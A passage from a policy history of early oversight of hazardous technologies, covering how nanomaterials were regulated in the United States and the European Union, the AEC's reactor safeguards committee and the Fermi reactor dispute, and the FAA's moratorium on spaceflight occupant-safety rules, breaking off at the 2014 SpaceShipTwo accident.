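A body with the power to decide would have made the most difference before the ferret experiments began, when reviewers could have asked whether the expected knowledge justified the danger and whether a safer design would answer the same question. By the time the board saw the work, the altered viruses already existed, and the board could only advise on how much of the results to publish.

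## Nanotechnology: coordination without a regulator

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials with features between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. When the United States launched a national nanotechnology programme in 2000, nobody had clearly linked an injury to an engineered nanomaterial, but toxicologists had reasons to worry about some. The government funded safety research and set up an office to coordinate the agencies involved. It left regulation to existing agencies, under laws that Congress had mostly written decades earlier for ordinary chemicals, drugs and workplaces.

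### Why small size can change toxicity

Engineered nanomaterials are made deliberately, whereas fires, engines and welding torches produce particles of similar size by accident. Examples include the fine titanium dioxide in some sunscreens and the silver particles in antibacterial clothing. Carbon nanotubes, which are sheets of carbon atoms rolled into hollow fibres, strengthen plastics and help batteries conduct electricity.

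Small particles are more reactive because they have more surface area per gram. For spheres, the area per gram is 6/(*ρd*), where *ρ* is the density and *d* the diameter. Titanium dioxide has a density of about 4 grams per cubic centimetre, so a gram of it has 1.5 square metres of surface if the particles are 1,000 nanometres wide, and 75 square metres if they are 20 nanometres wide. At the smaller size, the gram also contains 125,000 times as many particles. A safety limit in milligrams can therefore allow very different exposures, depending on particle size.

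Experiments on rats suggest that a particle's size affects how harmful it is. In one long-term study, rats that breathed about 10 milligrams of ultrafine titanium dioxide per cubic metre of air developed extra lung tumours. In an earlier study with coarser particles, tumours increased only at 250 milligrams per cubic metre. The comparison is rough because the studies differed in other ways. People may also react differently, because rats clear heavy loads of dust from their lungs poorly.

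The word "nanomaterial" is a poor guide to danger because size is only one of the properties that matter. Silver and zinc oxide particles release metal ions as they dissolve, long stiff fibres can lodge where round particles would not, and a coating can change how a particle behaves in the body. The lipid nanoparticles in some vaccines were designed to be tolerated and broken down. Bosso points out that it was never clear whether officials should regulate a material for its small size, its unusual properties or its intended use.

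### The initiative and the 2003 Act

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. It has no central fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's December 2015 report *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. Each agency pays for its own research, and the combined total grew from $464 million in fiscal year 2001 to a peak of $1.9 billion in 2010.

Congress gave part of the programme a legal basis in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which the House passed by 405 to 19 and President Bush signed in December 2003. The Act authorized the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, which the agencies had already set up by agreement in 2001. The office prepares the initiative's plans and budget reports, answers outside enquiries, and supports the interagency committee that runs the initiative. The Act also directs the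 office to promote early use of the technology. Its budget in 2013 was $3.0 million.

The committee has a working group on environmental and health implications, with 16 member agencies by 2015. It brings together the agencies that pay for safety research and those that regulate products, so that they can agree on what they most need to know. The Act also required outside reviews by a presidential advisory panel at least every two years and by the National Research Council every three. Both bodies had to consider whether the programme was paying enough attention to ethical, legal and environmental concerns.

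None of these bodies could keep a product off the market, order a company to test it, or make an agency spend more on safety. They could point out gaps in the law, which only Congress could close.

Officials wanted to prevent a public backlash as well as injuries. Many Europeans had rejected genetically modified food, and Bosso found that early writers on nanotechnology often warned their colleagues against provoking the same reaction. The Act therefore supported research on public attitudes and social effects. The National Science Foundation paid for two university centres on nanotechnology and society, and Bosso credits such funding with creating a network of experts independent of industry and government. Most of this funding had ended by 2016.

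Bills to renew the Act repeatedly failed. In 2008, for instance, the House passed one by 407 votes to 6, but the Senate never acted on it. The Act's spending authorizations ran out that year, but many of its other provisions had no expiry date, so the office and the reviews continued.

### Safety research as a share of the budget

The initiative has spent most of its money on discovering and applying nanotechnology. The figures below up to 2015 come from the Congressional Research Service, and later figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). The two later rows are for "responsible development", which also includes ethical and social research.

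| Fiscal year | Safety research, $ million | Whole initiative, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 48.3 | 1,424.1 | 3.4% |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 1,912.8 | 4.7% |
| 2013 | 115.1 | 1,550.2 | 7.4% |
| 2015 (estimate) | 98.9 | 1,487.8 | 6.6% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2,248.3 | 2.4% |
| 2026 (request) | 15.5 | 1,449.1 | 1.1% |

From 2007 to 2015, agencies devoted about $795 million to safety research, or 5 per cent of their nanotechnology spending, not counting one-off stimulus spending in 2009. Environmental groups thought this was far too little. The share can mislead because it also depends on spending unrelated to safety. It rose from 5.9 to 7.4 per cent between 2012 and 2013 mostly because the Defense Department's reported nanotechnology spending fell from $426 million to $170 million. The later decline is more worrying because the amount spent on safety research itself fell by almost half between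 2015 and 2024, even though the category had become broader.

### Carbon nanotubes and asbestos

The most influential hazard study tested whether carbon nanotubes could act like asbestos. Inhaled asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen, usually decades after exposure. The most dangerous fibres are thin enough to reach deep into the lung, durable enough to stay there, and too long for the body's scavenger cells to swallow. A cell that fails to engulf such a fibre releases substances that inflame the surrounding tissue. Some nanotubes have the same combination of length, thinness and durability.

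In an experiment published in Nature Nanotechnology in May 2008, Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdominal cavities of mice, because the lining there resembles the lining around the lungs. Some mice received long nanotubes and others short or tangled ones. For comparison, other groups received long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres or carbon black, a powder of roughly round particles. The team checked for inflammation after one day and again after seven, when they also looked for granulomas, small clumps of immune cells that form around material the body cannot remove.

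The long nanotubes caused inflammation and granulomas much like those from long asbestos. The short and tangled nanotubes, the short asbestos and the carbon black caused little reaction. Since the carbon black was also made of carbon, the results suggested that the length and shape of the fibres caused the reaction.

The paper's title describes it as a pilot study. The mice did not develop cancer, which would have taken much longer than a week. Injection also bypassed the lungs, so the experiment couldn't show whether workers would inhale enough long nanotubes to be harmed, or whether the nanotubes would travel from the lung to its lining.

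A 2009 study found that nanotubes inhaled by mice could reach the tissue just beneath the lining of the lung. In a two-year Japanese study published in 2016, rats that inhaled one long, stiff type of nanotube developed more lung cancers than unexposed rats, but no mesothelioma of the lung lining. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had already classified that type as possibly carcinogenic to humans in 2014, but said the evidence on other nanotubes was too limited to classify them.

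The 2008 experiment was an unusually early and specific warning. Few people worked with nanotubes at the time, and the results suggested that manufacturers could reduce the danger by making the tubes shorter or more tangled. But no official had both the evidence and a simple way to require every producer to do this.

### EPA's voluntary and mandatory reporting

EPA regulated most industrial nanomaterials under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical but did not have to test it first. In January 2008 EPA announced that a nanoscale form of a substance already on its list was not new if it had the same molecular structure. Makers of titanium dioxide nanoparticles therefore did not have to notify EPA under this law, but makers of carbon nanotubes did, because EPA considered nanotubes a distinct form of carbon. EPA's reading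 of the statute was conventional but did not address the main concern, that size alone might change a substance's toxicity.

That month EPA also launched the voluntary Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program. Companies could join a basic programme by sending existing information about their materials, or an in-depth one by helping to produce new data. By December 2008, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to join the in-depth programme. EPA estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had not been reported. It ended the programme in December 2009.

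Firms had good reasons to stay out of the voluntary scheme. A company that reported a possible hazard might attract regulators and lawsuits, while a competitor that kept quiet avoided that risk. The companies with the most worrying information therefore had the least reason to provide it, although a voluntary scheme can still help officials learn about a new industry. In 2006, Berkeley, California, had instead required local businesses to disclose what they knew about the hazards of their nanomaterials.

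EPA did better with its case-by-case review of new chemicals, which has covered more than 160 notices for nanoscale materials since 2005. It often allowed production only under certain conditions, for instance that workers wear gloves and respirators and the company keep the material out of waterways. For some nanotubes it also required a 90-day inhalation study in rats. These orders were binding, and EPA could issue rules to extend similar conditions to other companies. But officials had to review the materials one at a time, and companies could claim much of what they submitted as confidential.

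EPA's inspector general reported in December 2011 that the agency had enough legal authority over nanomaterials but lacked the information and procedures to manage their risks effectively. The report probably overstated EPA's legal authority. Bosso notes that EPA had not tried to use that authority to remove a substance from the market since 1991, when a court severely limited what it could do about asbestos. EPA had been unable to ban asbestos even after thousands of deaths, so it had little hope of banning a nanotube on the grounds that its effects in mice resembled those of asbestos.

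EPA made reporting mandatory in January 2017, more than seven years after the voluntary programme ended. Companies that had made or processed certain nanoscale materials in the previous three years had to report once, by August 2018, on their production, uses, exposures and existing safety data. Anyone planning a new form of these materials generally had to report 135 days in advance. But the rule required no new tests and exempted small companies, although start-ups were an important part of the industry. Congress had strengthened the underlying law in 2016, so EPA now has to reach a decision on the safety of each new chemical before it can go on sale, and can order tests more easily.

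If a maker claimed that its silver killed germs, EPA treated it as a pesticide under a different law, which gave the agency much stronger powers, including approval before sale. Without that claim, the same metal could receive almost no scrutiny. In 2017 a federal appeals court overturned EPA's conditional approval of one nanosilver product for plastics and textiles because the agency had not supported its finding that the product was in the public interest.

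### Guidance from FDA and exposure limits from NIOSH

FDA already had to approve drugs, many medical devices and new food additives before sale, and it kept these procedures for products that used nanotechnology. In June 2014 it issued guidance on identifying such products. It advised companies to consider whether a material had been engineered to have a dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres, and whether it had properties that depended on its size, even if it measured as much as 1,000 nanometres.

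FDA issued separate, nonbinding documents advising companies on testing cosmetics and on changing the particle size of food ingredients. It declined to judge nanomaterials as a class either safe or harmful. This approach was reasonable for medicines, because reviewers would see detailed data on each product anyway. It gave consumers less protection with cosmetics, most of which FDA does not approve before sale.

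The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency, did the most to turn early evidence into practical advice. It recommends workplace exposure limits, but only the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can make them binding. OSHA has not set limits specifically for nanomaterials, so the legal limits are generally those for the ordinary material or the most closely related one. The figures below are in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

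| Material | NIOSH recommendation | OSHA's binding limit |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon nanotubes and nanofibres | 1 (2013) | 5,000, for synthetic graphite |
| Ultrafine titanium dioxide | 300 (2011) | 15,000, for titanium dioxide |
| Silver nanomaterials | 0.9 (2021) | 10, for silver |

The two columns are not fully comparable, because some limits count all dust and others count only particles small enough to reach deep into the lung. Even so, an employer could in principle comply with the graphite limit while exposing workers to thousands of times more nanotubes than NIOSH considers advisable. OSHA can also cite employers for breaching their general duty to protect workers from recognized hazards, but such a case is harder to prove than a violation of a numerical limit.

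NIOSH set the nanotube limit at the lowest level that its method could reliably measure. It acknowledged that the limit might not be completely safe, because its animal data suggested that some workers exposed at that level throughout their careers could still develop early lung damage. NIOSH staff also visited companies to measure exposures and recommend better ventilation. Companies could therefore get good advice long before anyone had proved harm in people, but they could ignore most of it.

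### What researchers have found in workers and consumers

Nobody has documented an asbestos-like epidemic among people who work with nanomaterials, but there are some worrying individual cases. In 2009 Chinese doctors described seven women who had developed serious lung disease after working with a paint that contained nanoparticles. Two of them died. The doctors found nanoparticles in the women's lungs, but the workroom was badly ventilated and contained other hazardous chemicals, so outside experts doubted that the particles were the main cause. In 2014 American doctors reported that a chemist had become allergic to nickel after handling nickel nanoparticles without adequate protection.

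NIOSH has also studied 108 American workers who handled carbon nanotubes or nanofibres. Higher exposure was associated with changes in some markers of inflammation and scarring in the workers' blood and sputum, but not with a clear loss of lung function. The study measured exposure and health at about the same time, so it can't show whether the changes will lead to disease.

The absence of mesothelioma is only weakly reassuring. The disease typically appears 20 to 50 years after exposure to asbestos, and nanotube production became substantial only in the mid-2000s. If some nanotubes cause it in people, most cases would probably appear after 2030.

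The best-known consumer scare over nanotechnology came in 2006, when about 100 Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom sealant called Magic Nano, and several went to hospital. Investigators found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. Studies of sunscreen have also been fairly reassuring, because titanium dioxide and zinc oxide particles mostly stay in the outer layer of dead skin.

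The use of nanoparticles in food is more contested. Titanium dioxide whitens sweets and sauces, and the food-grade powder includes some nanoparticles. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority said it could no longer consider the additive safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA. Two years later a United Nations expert committee reviewed much of the same evidence and found no reason to limit how much people ate. The two bodies mainly disagreed about how to treat weak evidence of a serious harm, so more data might not have settled the disagreement quickly.

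### The European Union's rules

The European Union added provisions on nanomaterials to its existing laws on chemicals, food and cosmetics. Like the United States, it did not create a separate nanotechnology regulator, but it gave existing authorities more specific powers.

| Product | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial chemicals | Since 2020, makers and importers must register safety data on the nanoscale forms of their substances | Review of new chemicals; one-time report from 2017 |
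| Food | Engineered nanomaterials need approval as novel foods or additives; the label must say "nano" | Ordinary food law, with guidance |
| Cosmetics | Since 2013, most need notification six months before sale; the label must say "nano" | No approval for most ingredients, with guidance |

The chemicals rule addresses the gap that EPA left open in 2008, because a company must justify any reliance on safety data for the ordinary form of a substance. The rules have also led the Union to ban titanium dioxide as a food additive in 2022, while FDA continued to allow it, and to ban twelve nanomaterials from cosmetics in 2024, including forms of gold, platinum and silver.

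We can't tell from this whether Europeans are safer, since neither side has recorded much harm. European authorities clearly obtained more information and could act on weaker evidence, but their approach required more testing and kept some products off the market that may have been harmless. Compliance was also a problem at first, as companies registered far fewer nanoscale forms by the 2020 deadline than the European Chemicals Agency had expected.

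### A new department or the existing agencies

The most ambitious alternative for the United States came from J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official. His *Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology* (2009) argued that the existing system was failing even at its ordinary work and could not handle fast-changing technologies. He proposed a Department of Environmental and Consumer Protection that would merge EPA, OSHA, NIOSH and the Consumer Product Safety Commission with the two main agencies that monitor the Earth and the oceans. The department would have about 43,500 staff and a budget of $18 billion. Davies also described its design in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

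Davies wanted the department to focus on products, because the same nanotube may be harmless inside a car body and dangerous as loose dust. Manufacturers would write a "sustainability plan" for each product, describing its components, known hazards, and effects from manufacture to disposal. For most products, the company would keep the plan on file. For riskier ones, it would have to add labels or safety sheets, and the most worrying would need approval before sale. The government could also halt sales of a product that later came under suspicion, and the manufacturer would then have to show that the product posed no undue risk.

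The plans would have been useful well beyond nanotechnology. A car maker, for example, could have learned from them what was in the parts it bought. Davies also recognized that officials could never check every product, and suggested that the department regularly publish the number it should have reviewed but lacked the resources to.

The merger is the weak part of the proposal. It left out FDA, so cosmetics, food and medicines would have stayed outside the new department. EPA's biggest problems also came from the law it had to apply, and a larger department applying the same law would have had them too. Congress could have shifted the burden of proof without merging any agencies, and a reorganization on this scale might have distracted the staff for years.

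Bosso was somewhat more hopeful about the existing agencies. He argued that their technical and legal resources gave them "something to work with", even if critics found these inadequate. He also expected "nano" to fade as a category once products reached the market. A nanoparticle that kills bacteria is a pesticide and one that treats a brain disease is a drug, and each category has its own agency and campaigners watching it. But he thought that laws from the 1970s, and the court decisions and habits that had built up around them, made the agencies rigid. He described the 2016 reform of the chemicals law as a relatively modest adjustment whose value would take years to judge.

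Bosso's prediction about the category has held up well. Like Bosso, Davies wanted officials to look at products and their uses. They differed mainly over whether Congress could be persuaded to rebuild the system without a crisis, and so far it has not done so.

A third view is that coordination was enough because the danger had been exaggerated. Some early fears were far-fetched, such as the swarms of self-replicating nanorobots in Michael Crichton's 2002 novel. In 2010 the coordination office also dismissed more ordinary concerns, after the reporter Andrew Schneider wrote in a series for AOL News that nanoparticles could cause disease and that no agency was in charge of the problem. According to Bosso, the office replied that Schneider had wrongly assumed that nanoparticles were inherently dangerous, and that officials should balance an "essentially theoretical risk" against better products,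 economic growth and jobs.

The office was right that many nanoparticles are not especially dangerous. But Poland's team had published its results two years earlier, so the risk from long nanotubes was no longer just theoretical. The office was also poorly placed to reassure the public about nanotechnology, because it had a legal duty to promote it. The lack of known victims since then supports the view that most uses of nanotechnology did not need a special regulator, but it doesn't show that voluntary protection was enough for nanotube workers.

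### Scoring earlier oversight systems

A group at the University of Minnesota looked to the history of other technologies for a model for overseeing nanotechnology. The lawyer Susan Wolf led the project with Jennifer Kuzma, Jordan Paradise and others. The project's page at the Consortium on Law and Values in Health, Environment & the Life Sciences lists six oversight systems: those for drugs, medical devices, gene therapy, genetically engineered organisms in food, chemicals in the workplace, and chemicals in the environment. The team published case studies of the first five in 2009.

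In *Evaluating Oversight Systems for Emerging Technologies*, Kuzma, Najmaie and Larson studied the American system for overseeing engineered organisms. They asked experts to score the system on 28 criteria that Kuzma and colleagues had chosen in 2008, interviewed experts and interested parties, and studied the system's history. They then looked for features associated with good outcomes, such as public confidence, safety and a fair distribution of health effects.

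Engineered crops were a close parallel, because the government had also divided their oversight among existing agencies. The team concluded that this could leave some risks unexamined while subjecting companies to duplicate reviews, and recommended combining the agencies' responsibilities. They also favoured independent safety assessment before and after a product went on sale, early public involvement, and simpler procedures so that small developers could afford to comply. Stricter data requirements and stronger enforcement capacity tended to go with better expected results for health and the environment.

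*Gene Therapy Oversight* (Wolf, Gupta and Kohlhepp, 2009) considered whether the review of gene therapy by both an NIH committee and FDA could serve as a model for testing nanotechnology in people. Double review was appealing for treatments whose risks were unfamiliar and might concern several agencies. But the experts' scoring of the gene therapy case was only preliminary, and NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials in 2019.

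In *Nanotechnology, Risk, and Oversight*, Kuzma and Priest (2010) compared two ways of learning from such cases. One treats biotechnology and nanotechnology as whole fields, and the other compares particular products, such as engineered crops and agricultural nanomaterials. They found both useful. The narrower comparison is probably safer for setting rules, because nanosilver socks have little in common with nanoparticle drugs.

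The scoring method made the experts' judgements explicit and kept the team from considering safety alone. But it could not show that a feature caused a good outcome. The same experts scored both features and outcomes, so someone who liked a system overall might have given it high marks throughout. Five systems are also far too few to separate the effects of 28 criteria. The team rightly presented its findings as hypotheses.

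In 2011, after their team had studied several regulators, the project leaders recommended "dynamic oversight". Officials would begin with voluntary measures where they knew little and move to binding rules, or back again, as evidence accumulated. The leaders also recommended a stronger coordinating body, which would involve the public and work alongside agencies with real powers. EPA took more than seven years to move from voluntary measures to binding rules, which suggests that dynamic oversight would have needed a deadline for that step.

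### What remains in 2026

The initiative still exists. The National Science and Technology Council reported in April 2026 that the coordination office and the health working group were operating, and that 20 federal departments, agencies and commissions took part. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025) recommended that Congress renew it as the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure, with a focus on laboratories and equipment. The initiative was still considering the recommendation in April 2026.

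The President's 2026 budget proposed cutting funding for responsible development from the $53.9 million spent in 2024 to $15.5 million. Funding for NIOSH's nanotechnology research would fall from $10.5 million to zero. Congress decides what agencies receive, but if it adopts the cut, there is no obvious replacement for NIOSH, which produced the recommended exposure limits for workers.

Much of the remaining safety work concerns particles that nobody makes on purpose, such as wildfire smoke, fumes from 3D printers and tiny fragments of plastic. Researchers are studying them with tools they developed for engineered nanomaterials. NIOSH scientists, for example, adapted a method for examining carbon nanotubes to identify plastic particles in human tissue. The early spending on safety made this work possible, although nobody planned it in 2000.

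Some of the original questions remain open. In April 2026 NIH still planned to finish analysing its studies of whether long-term exposure to multiwalled carbon nanotubes, which consist of several nested tubes, causes cancer in animals. Poland and colleagues had published their warning almost 18 years earlier.

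## Two comparison cases: nuclear reactors and private human spaceflight

In most of the American cases, the harm officials feared never came. Those cases can't show how well early oversight works when the hazard turns out to be real, or what happens when the law requires a regulator to wait. Nuclear reactors are a useful comparison because an expert committee began reviewing them in 1947, before any power reactor existed, and serious accidents followed. Private human spaceflight is useful because since 2004 Congress has barred the FAA from making most rules to protect the people on board.

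### Accidents on paper

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee in June 1947 under the physicist Edward Teller. Doctors already knew that radiation could injure and kill, but no large reactor had yet failed near a city. The AEC owned every reactor in the country, so the committee advised the agency whose projects it might delay.

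Teller thought that engineers could not learn reactor safety by trial and error, as they had with cars and aircraft, because one error might endanger a whole city. *Controlling the Atom*, a history by Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker, quotes his conclusion that "the trials had to be on paper". The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to include equipment that would prevent it. If the committee's members could then think of a worse plausible accident, they considered the analysis inadequate. The first engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should rest on experience rather than theory, and left after one meeting, citing other duties.

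The method influenced what people built. When North Carolina State College planned the first university reactor, the committee asked for an inherently safe design. The college proposed a type with a "student-proof" safety margin, according to *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator. The reactor's chain reaction slowed sharply as it heated up, which made a runaway very unlikely.

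In 1955, Teller, his successor C. Rogers McCullough and their colleague Mills published the committee's reasoning in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*. They wrote that they had been "exceedingly lucky" that no runaway reactor had yet killed anyone, and that nobody could count on such luck lasting. They also thought that reactor operators had a moral obligation to protect the neighbours, because neighbours, unlike reactor workers, had not knowingly accepted the dangers in return for pay or interesting work.

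The paper described several ways a reactor could fail, including one that begins after the chain reaction has stopped, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to give off heat. If a reactor normally produces *P* kilowatts of heat, then *t* seconds after shutdown it still produces about 0.07*P* × *t*^(−0.2). For a large reactor that normally produces 3,000,000 kilowatts of heat, that is 210,000 kilowatts after one second and about 22,000 after a day. If the cooling fails, this heat can melt the fuel. The paper also warned that in an air-cooled graphite reactor, the uranium and graphite might burn and send radioactive material out with the exhaust air.

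Both predictions came true. In October 1957 a fire broke out in an air-cooled graphite reactor at Windscale in England, and the government banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Heat produced after shutdown melted fuel at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Teller's committee had correctly identified some of the main dangers with very little experience to go on. But this did not prevent the accidents, two of which happened in countries where the committee had no say.

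### The exclusion formula

According to Mazuzan, the committee had a rule of thumb by 1948 for how much land around a reactor to keep clear of the public, although people often date the rule to 1950. The radius of this area, in miles, was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts.

| Heat output, kilowatts | Square root | Radius, miles | Area, square miles |
|---|---|---|---|
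| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 30,000 | 173 | 1.7 | 9.4 |
| 3,000,000 | 1,732 | 17.3 | 942 |

The area grows in direct proportion to the reactor's power. The formula was based on an accident in which half of the fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, escaped in a drifting cloud. After allowing for the weather and the time needed to evacuate, the committee calculated that someone at the boundary might receive 300 roentgens, a dose that can kill. The committee also wanted no large towns or important industries in a further zone outside the boundary, but it gave no formula for that zone's size because too much depended on local conditions.

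The advantage of this rule was that nobody had to estimate how likely an accident was. However, it gave designers no credit for making a reactor safer, and it became impractical as reactors grew. A plant generating 1,000,000 kilowatts of electricity produces about 3,000,000 kilowatts of heat, so it would have needed an empty area nearly the size of Rhode Island. Electricity companies also wanted to build close to their customers to save on transmission lines.

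Engineers got around the problem by enclosing the reactor in a containment building, a gas-tight shell of steel or concrete. General Electric did this for a reactor at West Milton, New York, within 30 miles of Albany. The AEC increasingly accepted such buildings as a substitute for distance, and in 1956 it let a company start work at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City.

In 1962 the AEC replaced the formula with site rules based on radiation doses. *Advanced Reactor Siting Policy Considerations* (Belles, Flanagan et al., 2019) traces how those rules developed. They limited the calculated whole-body dose for a person at the boundary to 25 rem (a rem is roughly equal to a roentgen), a twelfth of the dose in the old formula. Yet by 1974 the AEC's staff thought a radius of 0.4 miles was usually enough. The distance could shrink this much because the new calculation assumed that the containment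 building would hold, apart from a small leak. That was reasonable if the buildings worked, but it made the neighbours depend on engineering that no severe accident had yet tested.

### The dispute over the Fermi reactor

In 1953 the AEC formed the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, chaired by McCullough, by merging Teller's committee with a group that advised on reactor sites. The new committee's most serious dispute with the AEC began in January 1956, when a company led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, between Detroit and Toledo. The company later named the reactor after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

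The reactor was to be a fast breeder cooled by liquid sodium, a type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Engineers had little experience with fast breeders, and some of it was discouraging. In November 1955 the core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test, in an accident that took about two seconds. The operator had misunderstood an order and begun lowering the control rods slowly instead of using the faster shutdown method.

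On June 6, 1956, the committee told the AEC that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without endangering the public. It wanted more experiments, particularly on whether the reactor might become unstable as it heated up and whether the building could contain a severe meltdown. One member, Harvey Brooks, also wanted experience with a prototype, because he believed new technology always brings surprises, many of which can be "matters of apparently trivial detail".

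The AEC's staff largely agreed about the gaps in knowledge, but pointed out that the company was asking only for permission to build and would have to resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor. The commissioners approved a conditional permit by three votes to one in early August. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit without reasonable assurance of safety, but he feared that waiting would delay an important programme. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told a congressional hearing that he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8.

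McCullough told the committee that the AEC had not gone against its advisers' advice, because it had tied the project to further research, though the AEC is commonly said to have overridden them. Still, a conditional permit weakens the later decision, because officials find it much harder to refuse a request to operate a reactor once the company has spent a great deal of money on it. This is the entrenchment that Collingridge described. Three labour unions challenged the permit on safety grounds and eventually lost in the Supreme Court in 1961.

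### A legal basis without a veto

The AEC also refused to publish the committee's report, which angered Senator Clinton Anderson and other members of the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy. Anderson got his chance to change the system in 1957, when the nuclear industry needed a law on accident insurance.

A study for the AEC had estimated that the worst accident it considered might kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause about $7 billion in property damage. The few experts willing to guess the likelihood of a major release put it between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year, but the study acknowledged that such figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Private insurers would not cover losses on this scale. General Electric warned Congress that it would stop work on a large plant in Illinois unless the government protected companies against huge claims.

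The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 provided up to $500 million of government insurance for each accident. Anderson added sections that made the safeguards committee a permanent legal body and required it to review every power-reactor application and publish its reports. The AEC also had to hold a public hearing on each application. The AEC disliked these additions but accepted them to get the insurance.

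Representative Chet Holifield proposed an amendment that went further, forbidding the AEC to license any reactor on which the committee had reported unfavourably, but the House rejected it. The AEC could therefore still license a reactor against the committee's advice, although the committee could now embarrass it in public, which it had been unable to do in 1956. Congress left the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power until the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. That law moved the committee to the new NRC, according to the NRC's *ACRS History*.

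### The accident at Fermi and later ones

The Fermi reactor started up in 1963. On October 5, 1966, while it was running well below full power, a loose piece of zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium coolant to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Engineers had added the plates late in the project as a precaution in case fuel melted. Operators shut the reactor down. Nobody was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped. The reactor ran again from 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

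The accident supports Brooks's general warning better than the committee's specific concerns. It began when a small part came loose, which had little to do with instability, and the melting was too limited to test whether the building could contain a severe accident. The lack of injuries does not show that the AEC was right to approve the site, because the same blockage at higher power might have done more damage.

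Other accidents are more informative. In January 1961, a small Army reactor in the Idaho desert ran out of control and killed its three operators, but the site was so remote that nobody else was in serious danger. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactivity. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable building and contaminated large parts of Europe. The reactors differed in other ways too, so the building does not explain all of the difference in how much radioactivity escaped. Still, these accidents are much better evidence for a precaution than anything in the gene-splicing or Apollo cases, because the hazard was certainly real and the precaution was tested against it.

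Investigators could also study each of these accidents and help other operators avoid repeating it. After Three Mile Island, for instance, the NRC tightened its requirements for operator training and control rooms. Even after Chernobyl, which forced hundreds of thousands of people from their homes, the rest of the world could learn from the accident. Because reactor safety has relied on both imagined and real accidents, we cannot tell from the record how well the committee's method would have worked alone, as it would have to against a hazard whose first accident nobody could survive or put right.

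### The 2025 order

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC. In the order, the White House (2025) told the agency to cut the safeguards committee's staff and functions to the minimum required by law, and limited the committee's licensing reviews to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

The committee still exists, and the NRC's web page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* says it still has a legal duty to advise on the hazards of proposed and existing reactors. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order* reports that the narrower role still applied to the committee's July 2026 meeting, and that the committee would do other work only if the NRC's commissioners told it to.

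Concentrating on new designs makes some sense, because a committee adds little by reviewing another familiar reactor. But someone has to decide what counts as new before the committee looks at it, and the loose plate at Fermi would hardly have seemed noteworthy. A legal basis protects a committee's existence much better than it protects the amount of work the committee can do. The 1957 law did prevent the president from abolishing the committee by order, whereas NIH's director could close NExTRAC, the successor to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, with an email.

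### A regulator under orders to wait

Private companies began carrying people into space in 2004 with the rocket plane SpaceShipOne. That December, Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act. The FAA already licensed commercial launches and re-entries to protect people on the ground, and it also reviews payloads for planetary contamination during licensing. The law let companies fly customers who gave informed consent. A company must tell customers about the risks and that the government has not certified the spacecraft as safe.

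Congress also barred the FAA for eight years from making most rules to protect the people on board, and called this a learning period. The FAA may still restrict or ban a design feature or operating practice in two circumstances:

- It has killed or seriously injured someone aboard a licensed or permitted flight.
- It has contributed to an unplanned event on such a flight that created a high risk of death or serious injury.

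The FAA can also set some requirements for crew training and for putting out cabin fires. GAO explains that these rules are meant to protect the public, since a spacecraft may crash on people below if its crew loses control.

The law thus makes much the same distinction as McCullough and colleagues did in 1955, between people who accept a risk and neighbours who do not. An important difference is that a reactor engineer understands the machine fairly well, while a space tourist can read a list of hazards without being able to judge how likely any of them is.

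Congress has repeatedly extended the ban, first moving its end date from 2012 to 2015 and then to October 2023. Short extensions followed, to January, March and May 2024 and then to January 2025. The latest extension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, runs until January 1, 2028. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* web page still listed that date in June 2026, and Congress does not appear to have changed it since.

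### The SpaceShipTwo accident

On October 31, 2014, a larger rocket plane, SpaceShipTwo, broke apart during a test flight over California. Its tail was designed to pivot upward and slow the craft on its way back from space. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, unlocked the tail too early, while the craft was still accelerating. Air pressure forced the tail up and tore the vehicle apart. Alsbury died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, parachuted to the ground and survived with serious injuries.

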